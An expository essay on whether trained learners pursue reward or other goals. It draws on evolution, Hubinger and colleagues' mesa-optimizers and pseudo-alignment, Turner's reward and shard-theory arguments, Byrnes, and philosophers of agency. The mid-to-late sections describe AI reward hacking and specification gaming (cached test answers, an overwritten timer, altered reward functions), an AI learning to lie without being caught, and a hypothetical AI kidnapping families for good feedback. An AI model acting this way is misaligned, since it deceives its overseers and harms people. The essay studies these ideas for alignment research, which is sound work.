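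Turke also argued that apparent counterexamples, in which behaviour looks wasteful, may still show the best strategy available, because it is easier to imagine a strategy that would leave more descendants than to foresee all its drawbacks. This is a fair caution, but it is too strong as a general defence, because someone can always propose another hidden drawback, and then no behaviour could count against the theory.

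The behavioural ecologists could point to real correlations. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men in the Amazon who had killed someone had more children, on average, than men of the same age who had not. John and Stamati Crook concluded that marriages of several brothers to one wife had increased fitness under certain conditions in Tibet. Symons accepts that such data can be interesting but denies that they reveal what people are pursuing. He remarks that people who step out of the way of trucks probably leave more descendants than people who don't, but nobody would study their offspring to find out how they avoid trucks. The correlation in Chagnon's data could arise whether the men wanted status or children.

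Some of the disagreement is about which kind of goal is meant. According to Symons, the behavioural ecologists vehemently denied that people consciously strive for fitness, and some thought that people would strive for it more successfully if they were unaware of doing so. On this reading, they were proposing fitness as a behavioural goal. That proposal can fit behaviour well in some settings. Foraging animals, for example, leave a patch of food roughly when its yield drops to the average for their surroundings, which is close to the best time to leave. Tooby and Cosmides think such a fit is worth finding, and that the next step is to discover which cues the animal uses.

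Fitness is a worse description of people in rich countries, because it predicts larger families than they have. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people on average have reproduced very successfully, since the human population rose from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years. But they credit food production and public health, and point out that improvements in these two areas could hide failures in many others. Couples could also have produced this growth without trying to maximize anything, because a thousandfold increase over 400 generations of 25 years requires each couple to have, on average, only about 2.03 children who survive to reproduce.

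### Searching for the best reward function

In all these cases, fitness is difficult to observe. Singh and colleagues found that a proxy can also do better when fitness is easy to observe. In their simulations, an agent's fitness was the number of times it ate during its life, and the agent could tell when it had just eaten. They compared reward functions that depended only on whether the agent had eaten with reward functions that could also reward things that do not count towards fitness.

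In the first experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes' positions varied between lives but stayed fixed within each life. Every closed box held food. The agent had to open the box and eat on the next step, or the food would escape. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing again at each step. In a harsher version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in the first half could raise its fitness.

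Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. In the harsher version, the best one gave a reward of 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open, or 0.3 with one open. It gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but only −0.01 for a hungry step just after opening a box, so opening even an empty box was slightly better than doing nothing. The agents practised finding and opening boxes before there was anything in them, and ate more over their lives than agents with the best reward function based only on eating. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

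The second experiment produced a much larger gap. A simulated bird lived among three short corridors, one of which had a worm at its end. The bird could see the worm only when it reached it. As soon as the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learned a model of its surroundings and used it to plan every move. Its reward depended on whether it had just eaten and how long it had been since it last took the same action in the same place. Singh and colleagues ran each kind of bird in 200 sampled environments.

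| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best function found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it usually ate once and then got stuck. Its model did not record where it had recently been, so the bird kept expecting food where it had found food before. But no new worm could appear there until the bird had eaten one somewhere else.

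The best reward function corrected for this. Its novelty term was 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last did the same thing in the same place, so repeating an action after ten steps earned about 0.89. Eating added only 0.147. The bird with this reward function still ate more than 370 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating, though someone who read the function without knowing its history might conclude that the designers wanted an explorer and hardly cared whether it ate.

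Rewards for exploring or practising helped because they made up for the learners' limits. The agents in the first experiment had too little time to find the best policy, and the bird's model left out something important. Singh and colleagues say that a reward for fitness alone would have been sufficient with enough time, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it cared only about its expected number of descendants. On this account, the advantage of a proxy should shrink as learners get better at learning and planning.

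The size of the advantage also depends on which reward functions the researchers included. They chose the novelty term because they expected exploration to help. They also included the reward for eating alone, so the best function could not do worse than that reward. It might only have matched it, so the gap is a real finding. The two agents also differ in what they pursue. The bird uses its reward function to evaluate plans, so it represents eating and novelty as goals. The agent with the boxes learns only the value of each action in each situation, so it may not represent any goal.

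### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

A neural network that plans, as the bird does, might get its objective from training rather than from a programmer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because its search for good actions or plans happens one level below the search that training carries out. They introduce the idea using evolution and the human brain, but treat the comparison only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that mesa-optimizers can exist. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more on the human case in their arguments about AI.

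The two searches fit together as follows:

weights that training favours = those whose behaviour scores highest on the base objective

behaviour of a network with those weights = whatever it expects to score highest on its mesa-objective

Training can evaluate the mesa-objective only through the behaviour that results. Suppose that one cleaning robot aims for clean floors but plans badly, and cleans 80 of 100 rooms. Another aims to fill its dust bag, plans well, and cleans 95. A training process that counts clean rooms will favour the second robot, although the first has the right objective.

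Hubinger and colleagues use the term pseudo-alignment for a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in every situation that may come later. They distinguish several ways this can happen and illustrate most of them with cleaning robots.

In side-effect alignment, pursuing the mesa-objective happens to advance the base objective. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will leave them clean, but it will scatter the dust and sweep again if it later gets the chance. Similarly, people can pursue sex for its own sake and, without contraception, have children as a result.

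In instrumental alignment, a learner advances the base objective as a means to its mesa-objective. A robot whose goal is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor as long as the floor is the easiest source. If it is near a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil. Similarly, a couple might have children for support in old age, and have fewer once they can rely on a pension.

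Hubinger and colleagues call both of these proxy alignment. In approximate alignment, by contrast, the mesa-objective is nearly the same as the base objective but contains some error, because the network had to learn its own representation of the base objective. A small error may not matter in ordinary conditions, but a powerful search could find the unusual cases where it does.

In suboptimality alignment, the oddest kind, a learner behaves well only because it is mistaken. For example, a robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist will clean diligently if it believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. If it learns that the dirt still exists, it will lose its reason to clean.

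All of this applies only if the network searches. Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms, such as plants, merely carry out responses that evolution selected in advance, and a trained network may do the same. The kibbutz children could also be responding this way, without searching for ways to avoid a sibling. A network that doesn't search can still respond to a proxy, but it has no mesa-objective and will not invent new ways to reach one.

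Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more useful when the task is varied. A network that faces ten mazes can store ten routes, but one that faces millions will do better with a general procedure for finding a route, which also takes up much less space than a list of answers. Training that favours compact solutions therefore makes search more likely, provided that the network is large enough to carry it out and that gradual changes to its weights can produce it. A penalty on computation time makes search less likely, because recalling an answer is faster than searching for one. Training is also less likely to produce a search procedure if the designers have already built one into the system. Hubinger and colleagues put these forward as considerations, and in 2019 they described the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood.

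## The view that reward shapes a learner without being its goal

Hubinger and colleagues compare whole networks and consider which ones training would favour. Alex Turner instead examines how a single reward changes a learner. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. The learner's values then depend on what those thoughts were about, which was often something other than reward.

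Turner's example is an evening out for pizza. On the way to the first bite, a person might think that it will be fun to see friends, that the shop is nearby, and that a slice close to the mouth is ready to bite. The taste then sets off a reward in the brain, which makes these thoughts more likely in similar situations. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would strengthen that thought, and over time the person would care more about reward. Turner accepts that this can happen but denies that it happens automatically.

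Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns only choices, so a reward optimizer has reward as a behavioural goal but need not represent it internally. People are an awkward case. Turner thinks most people who weren't especially hungry would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, but he suspects that people care about their own experiences, usually weakly.

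### The policy-gradient update for two actions

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods, show how reward can change a policy that has no information about it. Take a policy that chooses between a left and a right lever. It stores a score for each lever and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of left = e^(left score) / (e^(left score) + e^(right score))

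Equal scores give each lever a probability of 0.5, and raising the left score makes left more likely.

The training objective is expected reward, so each score should move in whichever direction raises it. The learner can't calculate that slope directly, because it sees only the reward for the lever it pressed. Instead, it takes the slope of the logarithm of the probability of that press and multiplies it by the reward. Working out the slope from the formula above gives two rules:

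change in the pressed lever's score = learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the pressed lever)

change in the other lever's score = −learning rate × reward × probability of the other lever

Suppose the learner presses the left lever when both probabilities are 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The left lever's score rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and the other lever's score falls by 0.05. The probability of pressing left then rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. A reward of 2 would double both score changes, a reward of 0 would leave the scores unchanged, and a reward of −1 would reverse the changes.

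A single press is a crude guide, but the changes average out correctly. Let p be the probability of left. Weighting the change after each kind of press by how often that press happens gives:

average change in left score = learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (reward for left − reward for right)

This is exactly the learning rate times the slope of expected reward. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh show the update both as a step up that slope and as a rule for individual scores. In the slides, the update also subtracts the average of past rewards from each new one. With an average of 0.8, a reward of 1 would raise the pressed lever's score by only 0.01, and a reward of 0.5 would lower it.

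In these rules, reward only multiplies the change. The training program uses the number, but the policy consists of two scores and has no way to observe, remember or predict a reward. The same rule works for a large network. The slope determines how to adjust each weight to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far to adjust it and whether to reverse the direction.

### Why the update does not settle the goal

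The lever example shows that a learner need not pursue reward just because it was trained with reward, but it doesn't show that trained policies pursue something else. The average update is a step towards higher expected reward, so if policies that work out what brings reward earn more than policies that just try to do the task, training will tend to favour them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*.

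The formula for the average change shows how much a small advantage could matter. The two levers could instead be two approaches to a task: doing it as intended, which earns 0.95 on average, and doing whatever the policy predicts will bring the most reward, which earns 0.97. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the policy starts out using each approach half the time, the average update takes about 3,300 tasks to raise the reward-directed approach to 90 per cent. If the policy starts out using that approach on one task in a thousand, it needs about 253,000 tasks to reach 50 per cent, and if it starts from one in a million, about 250 million. Real networks are less simple, since a change that helps on one task also affects others, but a lot depends on whether the policy ever acts on predictions of reward.

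In 2022, Turner saw little reason to expect a learner to pursue reward early in training. In his example, a robot is rewarded for putting trash in a bin in a blue room. It could do so because it expects reward to follow, or because it expects the wall to be blue afterwards. He asks why we would consider either explanation. He also points out that training for reward equally favours pursuing whatever always accompanies it, as in the red-door mazes. He adds that human evolution is enough to disprove the general rule that selecting for something produces a learner that pursues it, even if evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, as Pope argues.

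Turner then imagines that a person delivers the robot's rewards by pressing a button, and that the robot later learns how the button works and could press it itself. But training has reinforced its ways of getting trash into bins, and a robot that cares about trash can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect trash. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward circuitry for a similar reason. If the robot accidentally pressed the button early in training, the reward would make it more likely to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects. This advice implies that the result depends on what the learner happens to try.

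Turner argues that the mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning don't undermine this view, because they require the learner to explore far more than a real agent can. Under those conditions, the learner would come to place a high value on the steps leading to any large reward, however remote, and a person would end up crossing the world for cocaine. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

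Christiano replied that limited exploration would teach an agent to care about the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of an agent that learns from human feedback and can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out what will please the person giving the feedback. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI that learns like the brain might behave, answered that other features of training, such as a preference for simpler policies, could outweigh a small difference in reward. Which effect is larger is an empirical question and may depend on the training method.

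In 2023 Turner narrowed his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which update a policy without learning a model of the world. Gwern's lever example suggests that even these methods can train a network to pursue reward if the network receives past rewards as inputs. Turner also accepts that a broad mix of tasks might favour reward-directed thinking, as Cohen argues.

### Values that depend on context

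In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) apply these ideas to human values. On their account, people have many tendencies, or "shards", that influence their decisions in particular contexts, rather than a single thing they maximize. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person whose reward centre becomes active when a friend smiles. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, grow stronger and apply more widely, until the person has a general tendency towards friendship.

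*Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* describes another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and then to keep track of where one might be. In this way, a simple response to something in view could develop into a represented goal.

A version of the two-action update shows how reward can tie a tendency to a context. Suppose the baby's score for reaching is a weight, w, when a pouch is in view and 0 otherwise, and the score for not reaching is always 0. If w starts at 0, the baby reaches half the time. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one successful reach raises w by 0.05. The baby is then more likely to reach when a pouch is in view, but its behavior doesn't change when there isn't one.

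In this example, w was 0, so it contributed nothing to the first reach, but the update strengthened it anyway. So reward doesn't only strengthen the computations that produced an action. Turner corrected his essay in November 2022 because he had decided that his original wording about reinforcing earlier computations was not true in general. He now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

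Several tendencies can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. A tendency towards juice favours plans that the person expects to lead to juice, while a tendency towards friendship favours plans that involve friends. Neuroscientists have described a similar competition in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain promote behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing, and another structure lets the strongest signal through. The lamprey research supports the idea that behaviours compete, but not the claim that past rewards created each competing tendency.

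One difficulty is that the theory can explain almost any behaviour by adding another tendency. Someone who wants company at dinner and solitude at work may have two tendencies, or a single goal that requires different things at different times. To tell these apart, we could look for cues that change the person's choices without changing what they expect to happen. Independent evidence of which events their brain had rewarded would also help.

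### Turner's reassessment

By 2025, researchers often reported that language models were "reward hacking", and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says that it doesn't, and restates his position as three claims:

1. Reward is not by definition what a trained agent optimizes.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
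3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize their reward signal.

The two-lever policy is enough to establish the claim about definitions. The claim about reward functions is based on how designers use them. A designer might reward a robot for picking up trash as well as for binning it, because this teaches a useful step, but the designer doesn't want the robot to hold as much trash as possible. This claim is true of many reward functions but not all, since some represent goals quite directly, such as AlphaZero's +1 for a win. The claim about what trained systems will optimize is a prediction, which experiments could contradict.

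Turner thinks the term "reward hacking" has made this prediction look worse than it is, because it covers two kinds of behaviour. One is specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a model might write a program that stores the test answers instead of computing them. The other is optimizing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by altering the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner argues that almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never altered its reward function when it had the chance.

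The line between attacking the reward signal and specification gaming is not always clear. One commenter mentioned a model that had to reduce a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned 0. This might look like an attack on the reward signal, but another commenter suggested treating the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make the case specification gaming. Other commenters doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, since a model that will do anything to make its task look solved could be dangerous without caring about the reward value stored in memory. But a designer who expects a model to pursue that value has more reason to protect the mechanism that produces it.

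Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022, he reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started pursuing it early in training, before it had learned about anything called reward. People, for example, value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, so it already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about how to get reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. It may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AI systems always chase reward, and act accordingly. For these and other reasons, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then.

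He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously, and has stated what would prove him wrong. A credible published demonstration would have to show that when a system can either get a higher reward signal or complete the task, but not both, it chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A second, stricter prediction would fail only if there were also evidence that the system had not just learned the behaviour from reading about AI.

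This is an unusually specific commitment, but the requirement to influence the signal excludes an important case. A model that pursued reward but judged tampering too risky would keep doing its tasks, and might behave just like a model that cared about the tasks. Turner acknowledges that researchers can't yet reliably identify a model's reasons for acting. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may value reward. But it may also want reward for some other purpose, use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeat how AI systems talk in its training text.

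### Byrnes on designing reward functions

Byrnes also rejects the idea that the reward function is the learner's goal, but he gives it a larger role in determining what the learner wants. A program like AlphaZero that got +1 for losing and −1 for winning would become extremely good at losing. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes human brains as running a form of reinforcement learning in which innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry, supply the rewards. A learned value function then judges plans before the person acts on them. Experience tends to bring the value function's judgements closer to the reward function's, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations.

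Many people, for example, refuse to try a highly addictive drug. Taking it would produce a high reward, but their value function assigns the plan a low value, and they act on that value. Some alcoholics go further and in effect edit their own reward function by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes regards this as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that was rewarded correctly in training competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. The person may be glad of the result, but an engineer who had written such an agent's reward function would find it hard to predict what the agent would do next.

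The motives an AI learns can also match the reward function too closely. If its rewards depend on human feedback, it might learn to get good feedback by kidnapping people's families. A designer could stop the learning earlier, but the AI would then keep whatever motives it had acquired by that point, which might depend on the order of its experiences. Byrnes has no general solution to this problem.

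Byrnes also thinks most of the reward functions that AI researchers use are flawed because they depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. A rule that penalizes an AI when people catch it lying also rewards it for lying undetected, and he expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught. Human compassion works differently, because just believing that a distant friend is suffering can be unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns a model for recognizing other people's suffering when they are physically present. When they are absent, the brain keeps using the model but stops updating it, so people don't gradually learn that their absent friends' suffering doesn't matter. He presents this as a simplified hypothesis, and it needs experimental support.

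Turner and Byrnes both regard reward as something designers can use to shape an agent, but they give different advice. Turner advises designers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and to concentrate on how training can produce good ways of thinking. Byrnes wants far more research on reward functions because he expects them to strongly influence which ways of thinking develop. He would only have said that agents won't necessarily try to maximize reward. He notes that most reinforcement-learning algorithms do produce a reward-maximizing agent when given unlimited time in a finite, fully explored environment. In other conditions, whether the agent cares about reward depends on the algorithm.

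Christiano doubts that all human desires come from reinforcement learning on innate rewards, because he thinks this theory fits poorly with the details of people's fear of death or their desire for their children to succeed. Byrnes makes a weaker claim, that the reward function has an outsized influence on people's goals but is not the only thing that matters.

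## The view that having a goal depends on interpretation or function

Some philosophers deny that a system's goal has to be a target encoded inside it, although arguments about whether a trained system pursues reward or something else usually assume that it is. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having one. Fred Dretske and Patrick Butlin look instead at how the system came to behave as it does.

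### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent who takes the physical stance works from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle but involves far too many variables, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. An opponent who takes the design stance assumes that every part works as intended and works through the program's instructions, but by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining practical option is the intentional stance, in which the opponent treats the computer as wanting to win and knowing the position, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it.

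Suppose a chess computer could capture your knight, but would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. We can predict that it will leave the knight alone because it knows about the rook and doesn't want to lose it. Dennett uses a case like this in *True Believers* (1981) and calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. We don't need to know the code, and we would make the same prediction for a completely different program that played equally well, whereas we would need a new description of the mechanism for each program. The intentional stance often can't single out one move, but it can reduce the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. It doesn't help predict mistakes caused by design flaws.

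As with the bottle cap, one could attribute a goal to the lectern in Dennett's lecture room, such as staying at the centre of the civilized world. Dennett rejects this because it adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew the lectern would stay put.

This answer seems to make goals depend on what the observer already knows. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people's movements from physics alone and would gain nothing from the intentional stance. Dennett replies that without it they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. The lectern shows no comparable pattern because it does not reach one result in many different ways.

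Under the intentional stance, two different sets of beliefs and goals may predict a system's behavior about equally well, since a change in the beliefs can make up for a change in the goals. If no other interpretation does better, Dennett holds that there is no further fact about which of the two is right. He thinks this hardly matters in practice for people, because their many connections with their surroundings rule out most alternatives. A thermostat has very few such connections. We could say it wants the room to be warm, but with a different sensor and output the same device would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers let it detect shivering people, look up the weather and shop for cheap fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations would fit. So a system needs complicated internals to fit a detailed interpretation, even though Dennett doesn't require any of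 them to encode the goal.

Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board, but nothing in the program explicitly stated that aim. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, accepts that such descriptions are useful but asks what makes them true. He imagines several possibilities:

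- The program contains an instruction to move the queen early. It carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.
- The program considers the queen last, but its scoring rejects most other moves early in the game because they aren't aggressive enough.
- The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. Cummins remarks that in this case the goal is really the opponent's.

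Cummins reserves the word "belief" for representations that a system can reason from and check against evidence, so none of these programs believes that it should move its queen early. The differences between the programs also affect predictions of how they will play. The programmer's remark fits both the program with poor tactics and the one with the instruction until they meet an opponent who ignores the centre. Then the first might leave its queen on its starting square, while the second would still bring it out.

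### Treating organisms as agents

Biologists often attribute goals to organisms without claiming that the organisms represent them. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether these goals are facts, human projections or useful heuristics, and his answer depends on how biologists use the idea.

One use of "goal" covers any process that reliably reaches an endpoint, such as a tadpole's development into a frog or a salmon's return to its stream. Okasha suspects these processes may have little in common except that they remind us of a person pursuing an aim. If so, people are projecting the goal onto them. He thinks the best hope of finding a factual basis for attributing goals to them is to show that each process depends on an inner representation of its endpoint.

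Researchers who study animal minds ask whether an animal acts on something like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks some animals probably do, but he warns that complex behaviour can be misleading. The Portia spider makes detours to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey, as if it had planned a route. Experiments showed that it chooses its direction from moment to moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Dennett could reply that the intentional stance would fail to predict the spider's behaviour if an experimenter rearranged the lines, but a biologist who never tried this would still have the wrong explanation.

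Evolutionary biologists also talk as if organisms had goals when they explain why a behaviour evolved. They may say, for example, that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha denies that the bees really want anything, but he considers this way of talking a valuable heuristic. In Tooby and Cosmides' terms, the bees are executing an adaptation. A function belongs to a single trait, such as egg-eating, but a goal belongs to the whole organism and implies that its traits work together. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and it requires that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness.

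Sometimes this unity partly breaks down. Some male fruit flies have an X chromosome with genes that prevent them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. The flies have far fewer viable sperm, but the X chromosome spreads. A parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything a fly or an ant does promotes its own reproduction would misunderstand both cases.

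In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. Few if any organisms are free of internal conflict, and we still treat people with conflicting desires as agents. Okasha requires only sufficient unity but gives no threshold. The same difficulty would arise for a learner with many competing tendencies of the kind Pope and Turner describe.

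The biologist Alan Grafen developed the comparison between organisms and agents mathematically. A maximizing agent chooses the available option that scores highest on some measure. In Grafen's version, the options are the phenotypes (bodily features and behaviours) an organism could have, and the measure is a form of fitness. He argues that under many conditions natural selection leads organisms to behave as such an agent would. According to Wilson, Okasha examined this work and concluded that theory alone does not justify a general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to rely on evidence.

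Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends comparing organisms to agents because it helps biologists make predictions, a use that doesn't require any organism to be perfectly adapted. Biologists often work out which version of a trait would be best and use the answer to predict how the trait will vary. Gardner argues that "best" makes sense only relative to an agent with a goal.

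Suppose that a bird lays n eggs and that each chick survives with probability 1 − 0.1n, because a larger brood leaves less food for each chick. The expected number of survivors is:

n × (1 − 0.1n)

The expected number of surviving chicks is highest for a clutch of five eggs, at 2.5. If food becomes scarcer and each chick's probability of survival falls to 1 − 0.125n, where n is the number of eggs, the best clutch size is four. By treating the birds as if they wanted surviving chicks, a biologist can predict smaller clutches where food is scarce, even if no bird counts its eggs.

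Gardner also thinks that evolutionary theory identifies the right goal, which is inclusive fitness when relatives interact. Suppose an act leaves an animal with one fewer offspring but gives its full sister three more. With a relatedness of one half, the animal's inclusive fitness rises by 0.5 × 3 − 1, or 0.5.

To identify this goal, Gardner appeals to a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher and later extensions of it. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) quotes Okasha's reply that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. Veit adds that a concept's popularity among scientists doesn't prove that it is useful. But biologists can test a prediction about clutch size without settling what Fisher's theorem means. A successful prediction would support using fitness to explain how selection shapes clutches, though it would not show what any particular bird is pursuing.

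### Goals that come from a history of learning

Dretske's account concerns what learning does to an internal state. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarizes it, a piece of behaviour is an action when it results from an internal state that meets three conditions:

1. The state correlates with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce that behaviour when it is in the state.
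3. The system learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. At first, a state of its visual system merely tends to occur when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some of them, likes the taste, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Learning has given the state the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske would say that the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have reliably gotten the bird food, and the bird would not have learned to do so.

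The learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why evolution or a designer couldn't establish the same kind of connection. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement but thinks his conditions are still too broad, because they would count AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, as an agent. AlexNet learned from labelled pictures, and some pattern of activity inside it may have come to correlate with images of pandas. Training would have linked that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet has the function of classifying images but pursues no goal, just as a heart has a function without being an agent.

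He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. In training, AlexNet receives the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN receives only the change in the game's score, and its action affects what appears on the screen. It therefore has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can score later.

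Suppose one action earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a screen where DQN can earn 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9, so DQN should choose it. DQN can learn to do so through its version of the temporal-difference update, which uses the estimated value of the later screen to adjust the estimated value of the action that led there.

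Butlin calls behaviour like this instrumental. On his view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning, uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of increasing some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The two-lever policy in the previous section would not qualify, because pressing a lever doesn't change the situation the policy faces next. A program that only plans with a model supplied by its programmer doesn't qualify either, because it has not learned. DQN remains an agent after engineers stop its training, because its outputs still result from a past process of the right kind.

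Engineers could record what DQN does on every screen and train another network by supervised learning to copy it. The two would play identically, but Butlin counts only DQN as an agent, because the copy did not learn from the effects of its own moves. Somebody using the intentional stance would make the same predictions about both, so Butlin's distinction doesn't help to predict their moves, but it provides different standards for judging them. When DQN blunders, it fails to earn as many points as it could, whereas a copy that repeats the blunder does what its training selected it to do.

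A rat that presses a lever purely out of habit could have a goal in Butlin's sense if it learned to press because of what pressing led to. He is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what separates goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals.

### A learner that brings about something else

Freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with lamps, but that the movement's function is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the movement more likely evolved because it helped them avoid predators, but he agrees that the goal and the function can differ.

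The agent in the red-door mazes presents a similar problem if it reliably heads for red objects even when the door is blue. On Dennett's account, it wants red objects, because assuming that it does lets us predict where it will go. His account gives no basis for choosing between "red" and "bright" if the two fit equally well with everything the agent would do.

Butlin's account suggests that the agent's goal is still the reward that its learning tended to increase, so going to a red object is a failure even if the agent takes an efficient route. It is less clear whether to describe the goal as reward itself or as reaching the doors that produced it. Under either description, someone who knew only this goal would predict the wrong route.

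Dretske's conditions don't settle what the agent's internal state indicates. Throughout training, the state correlated with both red objects and doors. One could argue that it indicates doors, because acting on it earned reward due to its correlation with doors, or that it indicates red objects, because it responds to them. On the first reading, the agent heads for the red object because it wrongly believes that the object is a door. On the second, the agent is not mistaken about what is in front of it.

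Gardner treats organisms as fitness maximizers, and treating the agent as a reward maximizer in the same way might still help predict how a different training programme would change it. For example, adding blue doors should produce agents that find them more often. But Dennett's account is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what this particular agent will do in the next maze.

### A text predictor that writes as a character

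Suppose a language model has learned only to predict the next word in human writing. Given the opening of a story about a merchant who wants to buy a horse cheaply, it continues with the merchant complaining about the horse's teeth and threatening to walk away. A reader could predict lines like these by asking what would lower the price.

The intentional stance therefore works well for the merchant. But the same model also writes the lines of the seller, who wants a high price, so the model as a whole has no single goal regarding the horse. It is better described as aiming to continue the text plausibly. If earlier chapters show that the merchant always ruins his bargains by losing his temper, this description predicts another outburst, whereas the goal of getting a cheap horse would lead us to expect more careful words. Dennett allows several patterns to be real at once, so he could accept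 both the merchant's goal within the scene and the model's goal across many texts. His account leaves unclear whether the merchant's goal is also, for the moment, a goal of the model.

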